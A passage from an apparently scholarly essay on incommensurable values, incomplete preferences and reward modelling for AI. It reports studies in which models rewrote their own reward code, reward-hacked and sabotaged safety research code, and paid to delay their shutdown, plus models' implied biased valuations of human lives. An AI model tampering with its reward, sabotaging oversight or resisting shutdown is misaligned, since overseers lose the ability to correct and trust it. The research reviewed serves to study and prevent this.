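Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think developers should train a system on a learned reward only for narrow tasks, in settings where people are willing to put their values on a common scale. This limit is close to Finnis's list of permitted calculations. For a general-purpose assistant, they would replace people's preferences with the standards of a social role, such as being a good assistant. Everyone affected would negotiate those standards.

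A role does narrow the options. An editor who says nothing about a broken plot is a bad editor, and this counts against A even if the writer would have liked it best. But a developer who trains a model to be a good assistant still has to score how well each answer meets the standard for that role, and that score is again one number. The advantage is that the number now measures answers against a standard people have agreed on. Some choices will remain open, because two good editors can disagree about whether to start with the plot or the prose.

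The legal scholar Allan McCay has written about incommensurability and AI since 2018. In *Apples, Oranges, and AGI*, he summarizes his 2025 article on the subject, which makes three claims. Trade-offs between unlike values, such as justice and efficiency, may slow the automation of legal work. A system that handles such trade-offs badly would be only "super-ish", however well it did at everything else. Aligning an agent is harder when it has to choose between outcomes it cannot compare on one scale.

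McCay's claim about automation is the least convincing, because human judges have no common scale either. McCay needs to show that people respond well to these cases in some way that AI systems do not.

He proposes to find out with a kind of Turing test for incommensurability, and in 2026 he suggested developing a benchmark so that researchers could see whether models improve. These cases have no single right answer, so the test could not use an answer key. It could check whether a model rejects the clearly bad options, identifies the remaining ones as different in kind, and gives reasons that someone could act on.

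Bao and colleagues ran a similar test on a small scale. They wrote 91 requests in which values conflict, people reasonably disagree or important information is missing, and collected 364 answers from four models. Only 13.7 percent of the answers recognized the difficulty and dealt with it suitably, or 27.2 percent counting partial successes. Because the requests were written to expose this weakness, the figures do not measure how often it occurs in ordinary use. The study also did not compare these models with any trained without a single reward, so the failures might have another cause, such as a tendency to answer immediately.

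A reader of McCay's summary raised two objections to the idea of incommensurable goods. The first is that almost every action carries some chance of trading one incommensurable good for another, so anyone who took incommensurability seriously could never act. The second is that if there is even a small chance that the goods are commensurable, people should act on that possibility, because incommensurability gives them no reason to do one thing over another.

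Neither objection works. Someone who has no best option can still reasonably take a good one, as people do when they choose between a lecture and a film. The second objection fails because knowing that an exchange rate exists helps little. A developer who was certain that helpfulness and candour had a true exchange rate would still not know whether the weight on helpfulness should be above or below 0.56, and so whether to reinforce A or B.

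In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) starts from Isaiah Berlin instead of Finnis. Berlin held that values such as liberty, equality and mercy often have no common measure. Spizzirri infers that no set of weights is the correct one, so more knowledge would not help us find it. His example is a system for moderating online content, which has to balance free expression, users' safety, cultural sensitivity and factual accuracy. He thinks written principles are no better than weights, since telling a model to be helpful and harmless states the conflict between the two without resolving it.

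Some researchers keep the scores separate and discard only answers that another answer beats on every score. Spizzirri replies that this postpones the problem. A, B and C would all remain, and the system still has to send the writer one of them. He says it can use hidden weights, pick arbitrarily or ask a human. In his view, picking arbitrarily means giving up the claim that the system is aligned, and asking humans about every decision would take too many people.

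His point about postponement is sound, but he is too quick to dismiss arbitrary picking. If A, B and C are all good answers and none is better than the others, a system that sends any of them has done nothing wrong. A human editor with three good ways to reply would do the same. The danger is that the system might pick among answers that are not all good. Some weights are wrong even if there are no correct ones, and the danger would be hard to describe if this were not so. For example, a weight of zero for candour is plainly wrong if it makes the model tell every novelist that the book is finished. Spizzirri's argument requires only that reason leaves a range of weights open, which is much easier to defend than the view that all weights are equally good.

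Besides drawing on Berlin, he argues that facts about what people choose cannot settle what they ought to choose, and that any fixed statement of values will come to fit badly as AI changes the world. He therefore objects mainly to specifications that nobody can revise, and he accepts fixed ones for limited tools under outside supervision. Finnis's examples also support standards that can be revised, because a community can change its speed limit after a run of accidents.

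### Whether a trained system pursues its reward

The objection would be more alarming if training on a reward produced a machine that wanted as much reward as possible. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued against this assumption in his 2022 essay *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target*. In his view, reward strengthens whatever processes inside the system led to it, but the system may or may not come to care about reward itself, just as a child paid to practise the piano may grow up to love music, money or neither.

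Suppose training reinforces answers like B to a thousand novelists. The model might acquire a habit of pointing out the largest flaw in any draft, a general concern that people should know the truth, or a knack for guessing which answers the scoring program will rate highly. All of these would earn high scores during training, but they would lead to different behaviour when a frightened patient asks about a diagnosis, or when the model has evidence that nobody is scoring it.

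If Turner is right, a model trained on a single reward number need not be a maximizer. It could have many separate tendencies that no one has put on a common scale, as a person can care about friends and books without ever working out how much of one is worth giving up for the other. One could still invent a utility function that the model maximizes, but this wouldn't show that the model is a maximizer in any meaningful sense, because one could do the same for a robot that only twitches.

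Later experiments provide some evidence for each side. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Carson Denison and colleagues trained a model on a series of tasks with scoring rules it could exploit, beginning with simple flattery. They then gave it access to the code that calculated its own reward. It rewrote the code in 45 of 32,768 trials without having been trained to do so, while a model trained only to be helpful never did in 100,000 trials. The result shows that training can sometimes produce behaviour aimed at the reward itself, but that such behaviour was rare even after training that encouraged it.

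A 2025 study by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, supports Turner. They trained a model on programming tasks where it could get a high score by cheating, a form of reward hacking. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in ways that earned no reward, such as sabotaging code for AI safety research. When the researchers changed the instructions to say that cheating was acceptable on these tasks, the model still cheated, but most of the other misbehaviour did not appear. The same actions earned the same rewards in both cases, so the reward number alone did not determine what kind of system training produced.

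This weakens the last step of the objection, which infers the goods a finished system will favour from the exchange rates in its reward. Those rates determine which answers training reinforces, but a developer who raises the weight on helpfulness from 0.5 to 0.6 will still have to test the finished model to find out whether it has become less honest in general or has only learned to be gentle with novelists.

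## Small improvements, parity and incomplete preferences

Given any two reward numbers, either one is higher or they are equal. Joseph Raz described a choice that seems to fit none of these possibilities. Suppose that Maya could become either a lawyer or a clarinettist, and would succeed at both. Let A be the legal career and B the musical one, and let A+ be the same legal career with an extra $500 a year. The *small-improvement argument* runs as follows:

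1. Neither A nor B is better for Maya than the other.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. If A and B were equally good, anything better than A would also be better than B.
5. So A and B are not equally good, although neither is better.

An extra $500 a year doesn't settle Maya's choice of career the way an extra dollar in one jar would settle a choice between two jars with ten dollars in each.

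The argument was originally about preferences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Leonard Savage hinted at it in 1954, R. Duncan Luce published a version in 1958 that he credited to Howard Raiffa, and Ronald de Sousa discussed it in 1974. Raz, Derek Parfit and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong applied it to value in the 1980s, and Chang later named it. Few people would dispute the second premise, and the fourth follows from what "equally good" means. Philosophers disagree about the first and third premises, and about what to conclude if they are true.

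### Four explanations of Maya's choice

Raz concludes that the two careers are incomparable. The main difficulty is the same one that the Talentlessi example raised for Mozart and Michelangelo. A distinguished legal career would clearly be better for Maya than playing the clarinet badly for no money, so someone who thinks the two careers are incomparable has to explain why legal and musical careers stop being comparable when they are closely matched.

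Chang thinks they never stop. In *The Possibility of Parity* (2002) she argues that A and B are *on a par*, a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equal. For people who find this mysterious, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a definition from Wlodek Rabinowicz. One option is better than another if people rationally must prefer it, and two options are on a par if people may rationally prefer either. But someone who thinks Maya's options are incomparable could say much the same about them, so it is unclear what parity adds. Chang answers that when the reasons Maya has been given don't settle the choice, Maya can create a new one by committing herself to music. This is close to Finnis's account of the scholar's commitment.

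In *Is Incommensurability Vagueness?* (1997), Broome offers a simpler explanation. He compares "better" with words such as "bald", which have borderline cases. If possible legal careers are lined up from dreadful to magnificent, those at the dreadful end are worse than B and those at the magnificent end are better. Broome thinks it is neither true nor false that those in the middle, including A and A+, are better than B.

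His argument depends on a rule he calls the collapsing principle: if it is false that Y is better than X, and not false that X is better than Y, then X is better than Y. Suppose Raz or Chang is right, and for some careers in the middle it is false that law is better and also false that music is better. As the legal careers improve, we should reach borderline cases, where it is neither true nor false that law is better. But it would still be false that music is better, so by the collapsing principle law would be better, and these would not be borderline cases. The middle range would therefore need a perfectly sharp boundary, perhaps at a particular dollar of salary, which is hard to believe.

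But the collapsing principle has counterexamples. Suppose a basketball club ranks one player above another if the first is both older and tall. Sam is older than Lee and borderline tall. It is false that Lee ranks above Sam, and not false that Sam ranks above Lee, but it would be wrong to conclude that Sam definitely ranks above Lee. Broome could reply that "ranks above" is not an ordinary comparative like "better" here, but he would then need a reason to think the principle holds for ordinary comparatives.

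Chang has a different objection to the vagueness explanation. If people can't agree whether a man with thinning hair is bald, they can decide how to use the word, and nothing important is left to settle. But if Maya decided how to use the word "better", she would still have to choose a career.

The last explanation is ignorance. The philosopher Donald Regan holds that if we describe any two things fully enough, one is better or they are exactly equal. Maya may just not know how her life would go. This is plausible for careers, which is why Chang also uses a simpler case. Someone tastes a cup of coffee and one of jasmine tea and thinks neither tastes better to her. She would prefer a slightly more fragrant cup of the tea to the first one, but not to the coffee. She has tasted everything and is the authority on what she likes, so it is hard to see what she doesn't know.

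### Which explanation Finnis needs

Finnis's argument would fail if we simply didn't know which of the two careers contained more good. "Choose the greater good" would then make sense even if nobody could tell which career that was, and a judge with superhuman powers would do better than an ordinary one, which Finnis denies.

Vagueness would damage the argument less. An instruction to choose the best career would be clear in easy cases and indeterminate in the middle of the line, but it would not be senseless. Finnis's practical advice to look for good answers, and not expect a best one, would still be sound for Maya.

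Either parity or incomparability would be enough for his objection to the maximizer. Both imply that some sets of options have no best member. They also imply that no single scale measures all the options in such a set, because any two numbers on a scale are either equal or one is larger. Tollefsen and George, however, need incomparability, since they deny that a basic good can make an option better than one that offers a different good.

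But the small-improvement argument shows only that an extra $500 a year is not enough to make law better than music. It doesn't prove the strict new natural law position, which implies that no improvement in the legal career could ever be enough, as long as the musical career kept some appeal of its own.

### Ranking options with many sets of weights

Preferences can have gaps and still be orderly. Take again the two options whose totals depended on the exchange rate: A, with 3 units of health and 1 of knowledge, and B, with 1 and 3. Let A+ have 3.1 units of health and 1 of knowledge. This time, let *w* be the weight on health and 1 − *w* the weight on knowledge. The totals are

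A = 3*w* + (1 − *w*) = 1 + 2*w*

A+ = 3.1*w* + (1 − *w*) = 1 + 2.1*w*

B = *w* + 3(1 − *w*) = 3 − 2*w*

Now suppose that extreme weights are unreasonable but any *w* from 0.3 to 0.7 is reasonable, and that one option is better than another only if its total is higher at every weight in that range.

| Weight on health | A | A+ | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.60 | 1.63 | 2.40 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 2.05 | 2.00 |
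| 0.7 | 2.40 | 2.47 | 1.60 |

A+ beats A at every weight *w*. A beats B only when *w* is above 0.5, and A+ beats B only when *w* is above about 0.49, so neither is better than B. Maya's case has the same pattern, which involves no contradiction or cycle.

The example also separates limited incomparability from the unlimited kind. An option with *h* units of health and 1 of knowledge beats B at a given weight when

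*h* > 2/*w* − 1

At a weight of 0.3, the lowest allowed, *h* has to be above about 5.7, so an option with 6 units of health is better than B on every allowed weight. If a weight of 0.01 were rationally allowed, the option would need more than 199 units. If every weight above 0 were allowed, no amount of health would make it better than B on all of them. Someone who believes in unlimited incomparability in effect refuses to rule out any weight, however lopsided.

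The mathematician Robert Aumann worked out in 1962 what remains of utility theory without the completeness axiom. He showed that one can still find a single utility function that never contradicts the agent's preferences, but it also ranks pairs that the agent leaves unranked. Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok avoided this in 2004 by using a set of functions. If preferences between gambles satisfy independence, transitivity and a suitable form of continuity, there is a set *U* of utility functions such that

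X ≽ Y exactly when the expected value of *u* is at least as high under X as under Y, for every *u* in *U*.

If the set contains only one function, the preferences are complete and the result reduces to the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. If it contains more than one, the mathematics leaves open why. The functions might represent different reasonable preferences, as Rabinowicz's definition suggests, or different ways of making "better" precise, as on Broome's view. They could also be guesses at a single correct function that nobody knows.

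Gaps cause an odd problem when there is risk, because the rule can favour an option that is certain not to turn out better than the alternative. Suppose someone tosses a coin to decide which of two sealed boxes will contain A and which B, then adds 0.1 units of health to whatever is in the left box. The left box now has the higher expected total on every weight, so the rule favours taking it. But if the left box contains A+, the right one contains B, and neither is better. If the left box contains the improved B, the right one contains A, and again neither is better.

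In *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity*, Doody argues that any plausible theory for agents with incomplete preferences will violate transitivity if it obeys the principle that nobody should disprefer an option that never does worse than its rival. The rule with many weights satisfies transitivity but violates this principle. That seems the better choice, since before anyone opens them, the boxes offer identical chances apart from the bonus in the left one.

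### The money pump

The usual argument for completeness is that an agent with incomplete preferences can be led into a loss. Maya has a contract for A+ and swaps it for B, since A+ is not better than B. She then swaps B for A, since B is not better than A. She has lost $500 a year, although neither option she took was worse than the one she gave up for it. Someone who can lose in this way is called a *money pump*, because a trader could keep repeating the trick.

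Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, concedes that this version is weak, because Maya's preferences don't force her to make the second swap. He therefore designed a scheme that forces a loss. In a simplified form of this scheme, Maya starts with the legal career and knows in advance that a trader will make her up to four offers.

| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Law, minus $100 | She gets offer 2 |
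| 2 | Law, minus $200 | She gets offer 3 |
| 3 | Music | She gets offer 4 |
| 4 | Music, minus $100 | She keeps law and pays nothing |

Maya reasons backward from offer 4, where she might choose either option. So refusing offer 3 could leave her with music minus $100, which is worse than music, and could not get her anything better than music. She would therefore accept offer 3. This means that at offer 2 she is in effect choosing between law minus $200 and music, and might take either. So refusing offer 1 could cost her $200 and could not get her anything better than law minus $100. She therefore accepts offer 1 and pays $100 for a career she could have kept for nothing.

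In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley replies to arguments of this kind by proposing that an agent with gaps should never choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. In the simple case, Maya gave up A+ to get B, so she refuses A. This never requires her to act against a preference, because she does not prefer A to B.

The policy also removes the pressure to accept offer 1 in Gustafsson's scheme. After refusing law minus $100, Maya would not accept law minus $200, and after refusing music she would not accept music minus $100, so she has no later loss to insure against. But the policy only rules out options based on what she has already refused, so it doesn't forbid her to accept offer 1 if she expects to end up in music otherwise. To be safe, she should also compare whole plans before she starts and reject paying $100, because refusing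 every offer is better.

Gustafsson thinks that an option that is no longer available should not affect a choice, any more than money already spent should. If Maya does not prefer B to A, he sees no reason for her to refuse A just because she once held A+. But the philosopher Nien-hê Hsieh has pointed out that careers are a special case, because success in one depends on sticking with it. Finnis would agree, since he requires people to keep their commitments.

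Thornley also answers that he and Gustafsson are asking different questions. Gustafsson asks what rationality requires, while AI safety researchers want to know what advanced systems will do. A machine that remembers what it turned down can avoid the loss whether or not its reasons for doing so count as rational. Thornley writes that for about fifteen years these researchers had cited "coherence theorems" to show that any agent which does not maximize expected utility is liable to choose a strategy that is worse than another available one. He examined the theorems and found none that proves this. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, for example, does not involve losses, and the complete class theorem, another often cited, assumes completeness.

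John Wentworth and David Lorell then argued that gaps do make agents follow strictly worse strategies, and Sami Petersen responded with theorems against this claim in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023). A remaining worry is that an agent that follows Thornley's policy begins to act as if its gaps were filled. Once Maya has given up A+ for B, for example, she treats B as better than A. After enough choices, an agent might behave much like one with complete preferences and lose any benefit of the gaps. Petersen coined the term *trammelling* for this worry, which came up again in the comments on *What's Hard About the Shutdown Problem*.

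### Training gaps on purpose

Thornley wants to use such gaps to make AI systems safer. In *The Shutdown Problem*, he asks how to build an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. An agent that prefers the results of running longer has a reason to stop people from pressing the button. Making it indifferent would not help for long, because it would prefer running longer as soon as that offered it slightly more. A preference gap can survive small improvements, as Maya's does.

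He therefore suggests training agents to have no preference between any two courses of events that end in shutdown at different times, while keeping their preferences between courses of the same length. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley 2025) proves that, given some other conditions, such an agent will maximize expected utility while ignoring how likely each shutdown time is. It would then have no reason to give up anything to delay its shutdown.

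The training method lowers an agent's reward for repeatedly choosing the same length. Each earlier choice of that length multiplies the reward by a constant below 1. If the constant is 0.9 and an agent has already chosen the short course three times, a fourth short course earns 0.9³, or about 73 percent, of what an equally good performance on the long course would earn. The agent earns the most by varying the length and performing as well as it can each time. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, Thornley and colleagues first tried this on simple agents that collect coins in a grid.

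In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) extended the method to neural-network agents and language models. Their April results for a language model looked almost perfect, but the team later found that the order of the options had partly caused them. An October update to the paper reports new experiments with four larger models and randomized option order. In a typical question, a model could shut down early and produce work scoring 5 or 3, or shut down late and produce work scoring 9 or 7. The goal was for the model to vary between the early 5 and the late 9 and avoid the other two options.

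The trained models split their choices between early and late shutdown fairly evenly. On a scale where 1 means an even split, they scored between 0.65 and 0.88, while models trained with a conventional reward scored below 0.06. They also nearly always chose the better work for a given shutdown time. These results are evidence of a gap rather than indifference, because an agent that was indifferent between the early 5 and the late 7 would always choose the late 9 over the early 5.

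A harder test let the models delay shutdown by accepting lower scores. In one question, a model had a 65 percent chance of early shutdown, when its work would score 3, and a 35 percent chance of late shutdown, when it would score 9. By spending effort on managing its own running time, it could cut the chance of early shutdown to 25 percent, but its scores would fall to 1 and 7. This would raise the expected score from 5.1 to 5.5, although the work would be worse whenever shutdown came. A model with the intended gap should decline. The table shows how often models accepted lower scores to delay shutdown, including on a second set of questions where the gain was small.

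| Model | Conventional reward | Trained for gaps | Conventional reward, small gain | Trained for gaps, small gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87% | 68% | 71% | 45% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98% | 93% | 91% | 73% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86% | 66% | 76% | 48% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94% | 75% | 93% | 71% |

All four models improved, but on the main test they still paid to delay shutdown about two thirds of the time or more. The models were also small and answered hypothetical questions, so the results are weak evidence of how a far more capable agent would behave with real control over its own shutdown.

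Thorstad (2026) objects in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that gaps of this kind make agents much less useful. In one example, a game lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that extends it to five, giving the agent time to collect more coins. An agent with the intended gap presses the button only half the time, however many extra coins there are. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness does not count this loss, because it is relative to the game length the agent chose. Thorstad also doubts that the loss is justified, because he thinks an agent that cares about what people want may take a request to shut down as a warning that continuing would be harmful, and comply.

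In this research, the gap in the agent's preferences concerns when it is shut down, not basic goods, and its trainers put the gap there deliberately. The research still shows that training on a single reward number need not produce an agent that ranks every option, at least when the reward depends on the agent's earlier choices.

### Whether language models already rank everything

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, found that without such training, language models' preferences seem to become more complete and transitive as the models get larger. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and an asteroid devastating the Earth. They asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer and told them to answer only "A" or "B". They asked most questions ten times and presented each pair in both orders. They used the answers to estimate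 an average utility for each outcome and the amount of random variation around it.

Larger models gave the same answer more consistently, and their choices fitted a utility function better. For the largest models, cycles like the tea drinker's appeared in less than 1 percent of the sampled triples of outcomes, compared with the 25 percent expected from random answers. Their preferences between gambles also came closer to fitting expected utility. In open-ended questions, these models named the outcome with the highest estimated utility more than 60 percent of the time.

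Some of the implied exchange rates were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices fitted a utility function in which one Japanese life was worth about ten American ones. Mazeika and colleagues note that asking the same model directly whether it values one country's people above another's may get a denial. They take the choices to reveal hidden values, but the method would also produce an exchange rate for a model that had no settled view but had to answer.

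All the models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures do not describe current systems. Researchers also disagree about how stable such answers are. Mazeika and colleagues varied the language, wording and labels in tests of GPT-4o and a smaller version of it, and the estimated utilities barely changed. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found that language models' answers to surveys of cultural values varied a great deal with the format of the questions.

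The finding about transitivity is stronger than the one about completeness. Mazeika and colleagues measure completeness by how decisively a model answers, and their instructions do not let it answer that it cannot compare the options. When models were undecided, they often picked the same letter with the options in either order. GPT-4o tended to favour "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured "B". The researchers count this as a 50–50 split and interpret it as indifference. They support this by showing that the resulting utilities predict other choices better. But a model with a preference gap would also have to give an answer, and might fall back on a favourite letter too.

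A single forced choice cannot reveal incomparability, but a pattern of them could provide some evidence. Suppose a chooser picks a new weight at random between 0.3 and 0.7 for each question about options A, A+ and B in the table of weights. It will choose A over B 50 percent of the time, A+ over B 53 percent of the time, and A+ over A every time. A chooser that was indifferent between A and B would instead choose A+ over B almost every time, because A+ is slightly better than A.

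The test also needs a small improvement to B, because the statistical model in *Utility Engineering* could reproduce the first pattern by giving B a utility that varies a lot from one question to the next. That explanation fails if an improved B also beats B every time while all the comparisons between the two kinds of option stay close to even.

Even this would not establish that the options are incomparable. An agent could give the same answers because it regards A and B as on a par, because it finds "better" vague, or because its preferences are complete at every moment but keep changing. Researchers could add a third answer, "neither is better, and they are not equal", but a model might choose it only because its training rewarded tactful replies. A model that ranked all 500 outcomes firmly would not refute Finnis either, since alphabetical order also ranks them completely and without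 cycles.

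## Human judgments that no single reward can fit

Developers often build a reward model by showing people two answers at a time and asking which they prefer. The model gives each answer one number, so it can reproduce those choices only if they roughly follow a single ranking. Often they do not. The goods behind the choices may have no common scale, but several other explanations would also fit the data.

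### How a reward model learns from choices

The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the usual method in 1952. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), it still underlies the most common way of training a reward model. If r_A and r_B are the scores of answers A and B, the *Bradley-Terry model* is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50 percent, a lead of 0.69 gives about 67 percent, and a lead of 2 gives about 88 percent.

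To fit the scores, a training program calculates the probability that the formula gave each recorded choice. The penalty for each choice is the negative logarithm of that probability, which is near zero for an expected choice and grows as the choice becomes more surprising. The program then adjusts the reward model to reduce the average penalty. The reward model is a neural network that takes both the request and the answer as input, so it can also score answers that nobody has compared.

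The model sets the odds that people prefer A to B at exp(r_A − r_B). If raters prefer A to B by two to one and B to C by two to one, the model has to predict that they prefer A to C by four to one, or 80 percent of the time. It can't predict that most of them prefer C to A. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists transitivity and the absence of differences between raters among the model's assumptions, and warns that real data often violate them.

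Even a reward that fit people's judgments perfectly would not show how good the answers are. Suppose 99 out of 100 raters prefer a letter without a misplaced comma to the same letter with it, while 60 out of 100 prefer a gentle account of a diagnosis to a blunt one. The formula puts the two letters 4.6 points apart and the two accounts 0.4 points apart, but nobody thinks the comma matters eleven times as much. The gap reflects how reliably people choose one answer over the other, and Finnis could accept it as a measure of that.

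### Three consistent raters and a cycle

Suppose someone asks for a wedding toast, and the model writes a funny one (A), a moving one (B) and a short one (C). Three raters rank them as follows.

| Rater | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Two thirds of the raters prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three toasts the same score, so it predicts 50 percent for every pair. Raising A's score slightly would improve the prediction for A against B, but it would worsen the prediction for C against A by slightly more. The average penalty for this fit is 0.693, compared with 0.637 for a model that could predict 67 percent for the preferred toast in each pair.

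Each rater has a strict and consistent ranking of the toasts, but anyone who saw only the scores would think the raters didn't care which one they got. The cycle comes from pooling their choices, the kind of problem Arrow's theorem describes. It would still appear if each rater measured only how much pleasure each toast gave, so it is not evidence that the toasts are incomparable.

The survey *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) mentions one remedy, fitting the model to one person's choices at a time. But a single person rarely provides enough data. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) reports that people who rated language models' answers had stable differences in what they rewarded, but that estimates for each person were poorly reproducible because their histories were short.

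Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, ties aside, a set of scores can match the majority's preference on every pair of answers exactly when those preferences contain no cycle. They assume that each rater ranks the answers consistently, so any cycle comes from disagreement between raters. With three answers, about 6 percent of the possible ways of dividing raters among the six rankings produce a cycle. If raters draw their rankings at random, with a fixed limit on how strongly they favour any answer, then as the number of answers grows, a cycle becomes almost certain and an answer that beats every other by a majority becomes very unlikely.

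Real ratings are less chaotic. In *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) had professional designers compare pictures from four image generators on nine criteria. Five designers judged each criterion on 80 prompts, with no ties allowed. The majority's preferences contained a cycle on 6 to 15 percent of prompts, depending on the criterion, compared with 21 percent if the designers had ranked at random. No individual designer's choices contained a cycle, perhaps partly because designers kept comparing until they had settled on a ranking.

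The correlations between the designers' rankings imply that two designers put a given pair of pictures in the same order only 55 to 61 percent of the time. Zhu and colleagues infer from the low cycle rates that the designers share a weak common ranking, blurred by noise, and are not divided into factions with incompatible tastes. That inference is too strong, because low cycle rates count against three-way splits like the one over the toasts but not against two-way splits. If three designers have one ranking and the other two have the reverse, the majority's ranking is that of the larger group, and there is no cycle.

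Some much larger collections could hardly reveal a cycle. For *LFQA-HP-1M*, Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) assembled 1.3 million human preferences between long answers to questions. Most of the material comes from online forums, where they treated a comment as preferred if it had a higher score than an earlier one. Scores always form a ranking, so preferences inferred this way can't form a cycle, however much the voters disagreed. The paper's intransitivity rates, from 4.7 to 15.3 percent, are for AI judges, not people.

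### Noise, disagreement and circular preferences

If raters split over two answers, they may be answering unreliably or they may want different things. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small test of reliability in which ten people repeated 75 comparisons of chatbot answers after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68 percent of the time. The figure was 59 percent (17 of 29) where they had first called one answer only slightly better, and 74 percent for the other 46 comparisons. Noise would produce this pattern, because people should make more mistakes when the answers are close. But someone who found two answers impossible to compare might also have ticked "slightly better" and later picked the other answer.

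Disagreement between people is common too. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two collections in which several people had judged each pair of answers. Excluding pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference, raters favoured different answers on 39 percent of 10,000 pairs in MultiPref and 24 percent of 12,000 pairs in HelpSteer2. In the samples of disputed pairs that the researchers read, the length of the answers played a part in about 40 percent of disputes, while errors played a part in 14 percent in MultiPref and 24 percent in HelpSteer2. They conclude that most of the disagreement comes from taste or unclear requests rather than careless rating.

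A person's unreliability is easy to confuse with disagreement between people. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, found that human verdicts on difficult pairs of answers were inconsistent 33 percent of the time when the order of the answers was reversed. But different people judged the two orders, so the figure includes both causes.

Pairwise choices can also hide what raters disagree about. If one rater ranks the toasts ABC and another ranks them CBA, every pair splits evenly and the natural compromise is B. If the rankings are BAC and CAB, every pair still splits evenly, but the natural compromise is A. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that, in general, researchers need rankings of three or more answers to identify different types of rater.

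A single person's preferences might also run in a circle. In 1969 the psychologist Amos Tversky looked for such preferences using a series of gambles in which the chance of winning rose slightly as the prize fell. The first gamble offered 7 chances in 24 of winning $5.00, the second 8 in 24 of winning $4.75, and so on to 11 in 24 of winning $4.00. He selected eight people whose early choices looked circular and had each of them compare every pair 20 times. Between neighbouring gambles, several usually chose the bigger prize, apparently ignoring the small difference in the odds. But they preferred the last gamble to the first, because the difference between those two was too large to ignore.

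Later researchers doubted that this showed intransitivity. Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne reanalysed the data in 1985 and found a statistically clear violation in only one of the eight people. In 2011 Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober argued that people may switch between rankings that are each consistent. Someone who ranked the toasts ABC on Monday, BCA on Tuesday and CAB on Wednesday would produce the same cycle as the three raters. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) similarly explains apparent cycles in language models' choices.

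A simple calculation can separate switching from true intransitivity. Any one ranking agrees with at most two of the three choices "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", so if people only switch between rankings, the rates at which they make these three choices can't add up to more than 2. The toast cycle is at the limit, because 3 × 2/3 = 2. Someone who made each choice 80 percent of the time would reach 2.4, so they would have to be intransitive at some moments. In new experiments, Regenwetter and his co-authors found that switching could account for the choices of nearly all their participants.

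Someone's preferences could still become intransitive if they choose whichever option wins on more criteria, as in the choice between archivist, teacher and gardener. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) treats measures such as accuracy and speed as voters on which language model is best, and finds cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects in a standard test. That figure overstates the problem, because a subject counts if any three of the six measures produce a cycle among any three models.

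### What a forced choice leaves out

Some raters may be unable to compare two answers. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments by the economists Cettolin and Riedl (2019) and Nielsen and Rigotti (2023) as evidence that people have such incomplete preferences. But the collections described here gave raters no separate way to report this. The designers had to choose one of the two, while the MultiPref raters could call a tie, which might mean either that the answers were equally good or that the rater could not compare them.

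Allowing ties greatly changes how much people seem to agree. *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026) reports that two people judging the same research ideas gave the same verdict 44 percent of the time and preferred opposite sides 10 percent of the time. In the remaining 46 percent, one called a tie and the other named a winner. If everyone had been required to name a winner, many of these ties would have turned into apparent agreement or disagreement by chance.

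Suppose ten raters all say they can't compare two answers but must choose one anyway. If five pick each answer, the Bradley-Terry model gives the answers equal scores. It does the same if five raters strongly prefer the first answer and five strongly prefer the second, or if all ten think the answers are equally good. A developer has good reason to treat these cases differently, perhaps by asking the user when raters have strong opposing preferences and sending either answer when raters think both are equally good.

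The following observations would help to tell the causes apart.

| Cause | What would point to it |
|---|---|
| Noise | A rater reverses earlier choices, mostly between close options, and a small improvement to one option makes it win more often |
| Disagreement | Each rater repeats the same choices, but the raters differ from one another |
| Intransitivity in one person | The rater's rates for the three choices in a cycle add up to more than 2 |
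| Inability to compare | The rater declines to rank two options, and still declines after a small improvement to either one |

A "cannot say" button would need some care, because tired raters could use it to skip hard questions.

Developers often filter out pairs on which raters disagree before training starts, a practice to which Bao and colleagues object. The public release of HelpSteer2, for example, omits samples with high disagreement. Keeping these pairs does not solve the problem if the reward model has only one scale. Zhang and colleagues trained a Bradley-Terry model on the majority's judgments in MultiPref. When most raters called a pair a tie, the model still gave the higher-scoring response a 66 percent chance of winning on average, compared with 79 percent when the raters agreed on a winner. Its predictions were about as decisive on pairs that divided the raters as on pairs where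 they agreed.

### Learning preferences without a scale

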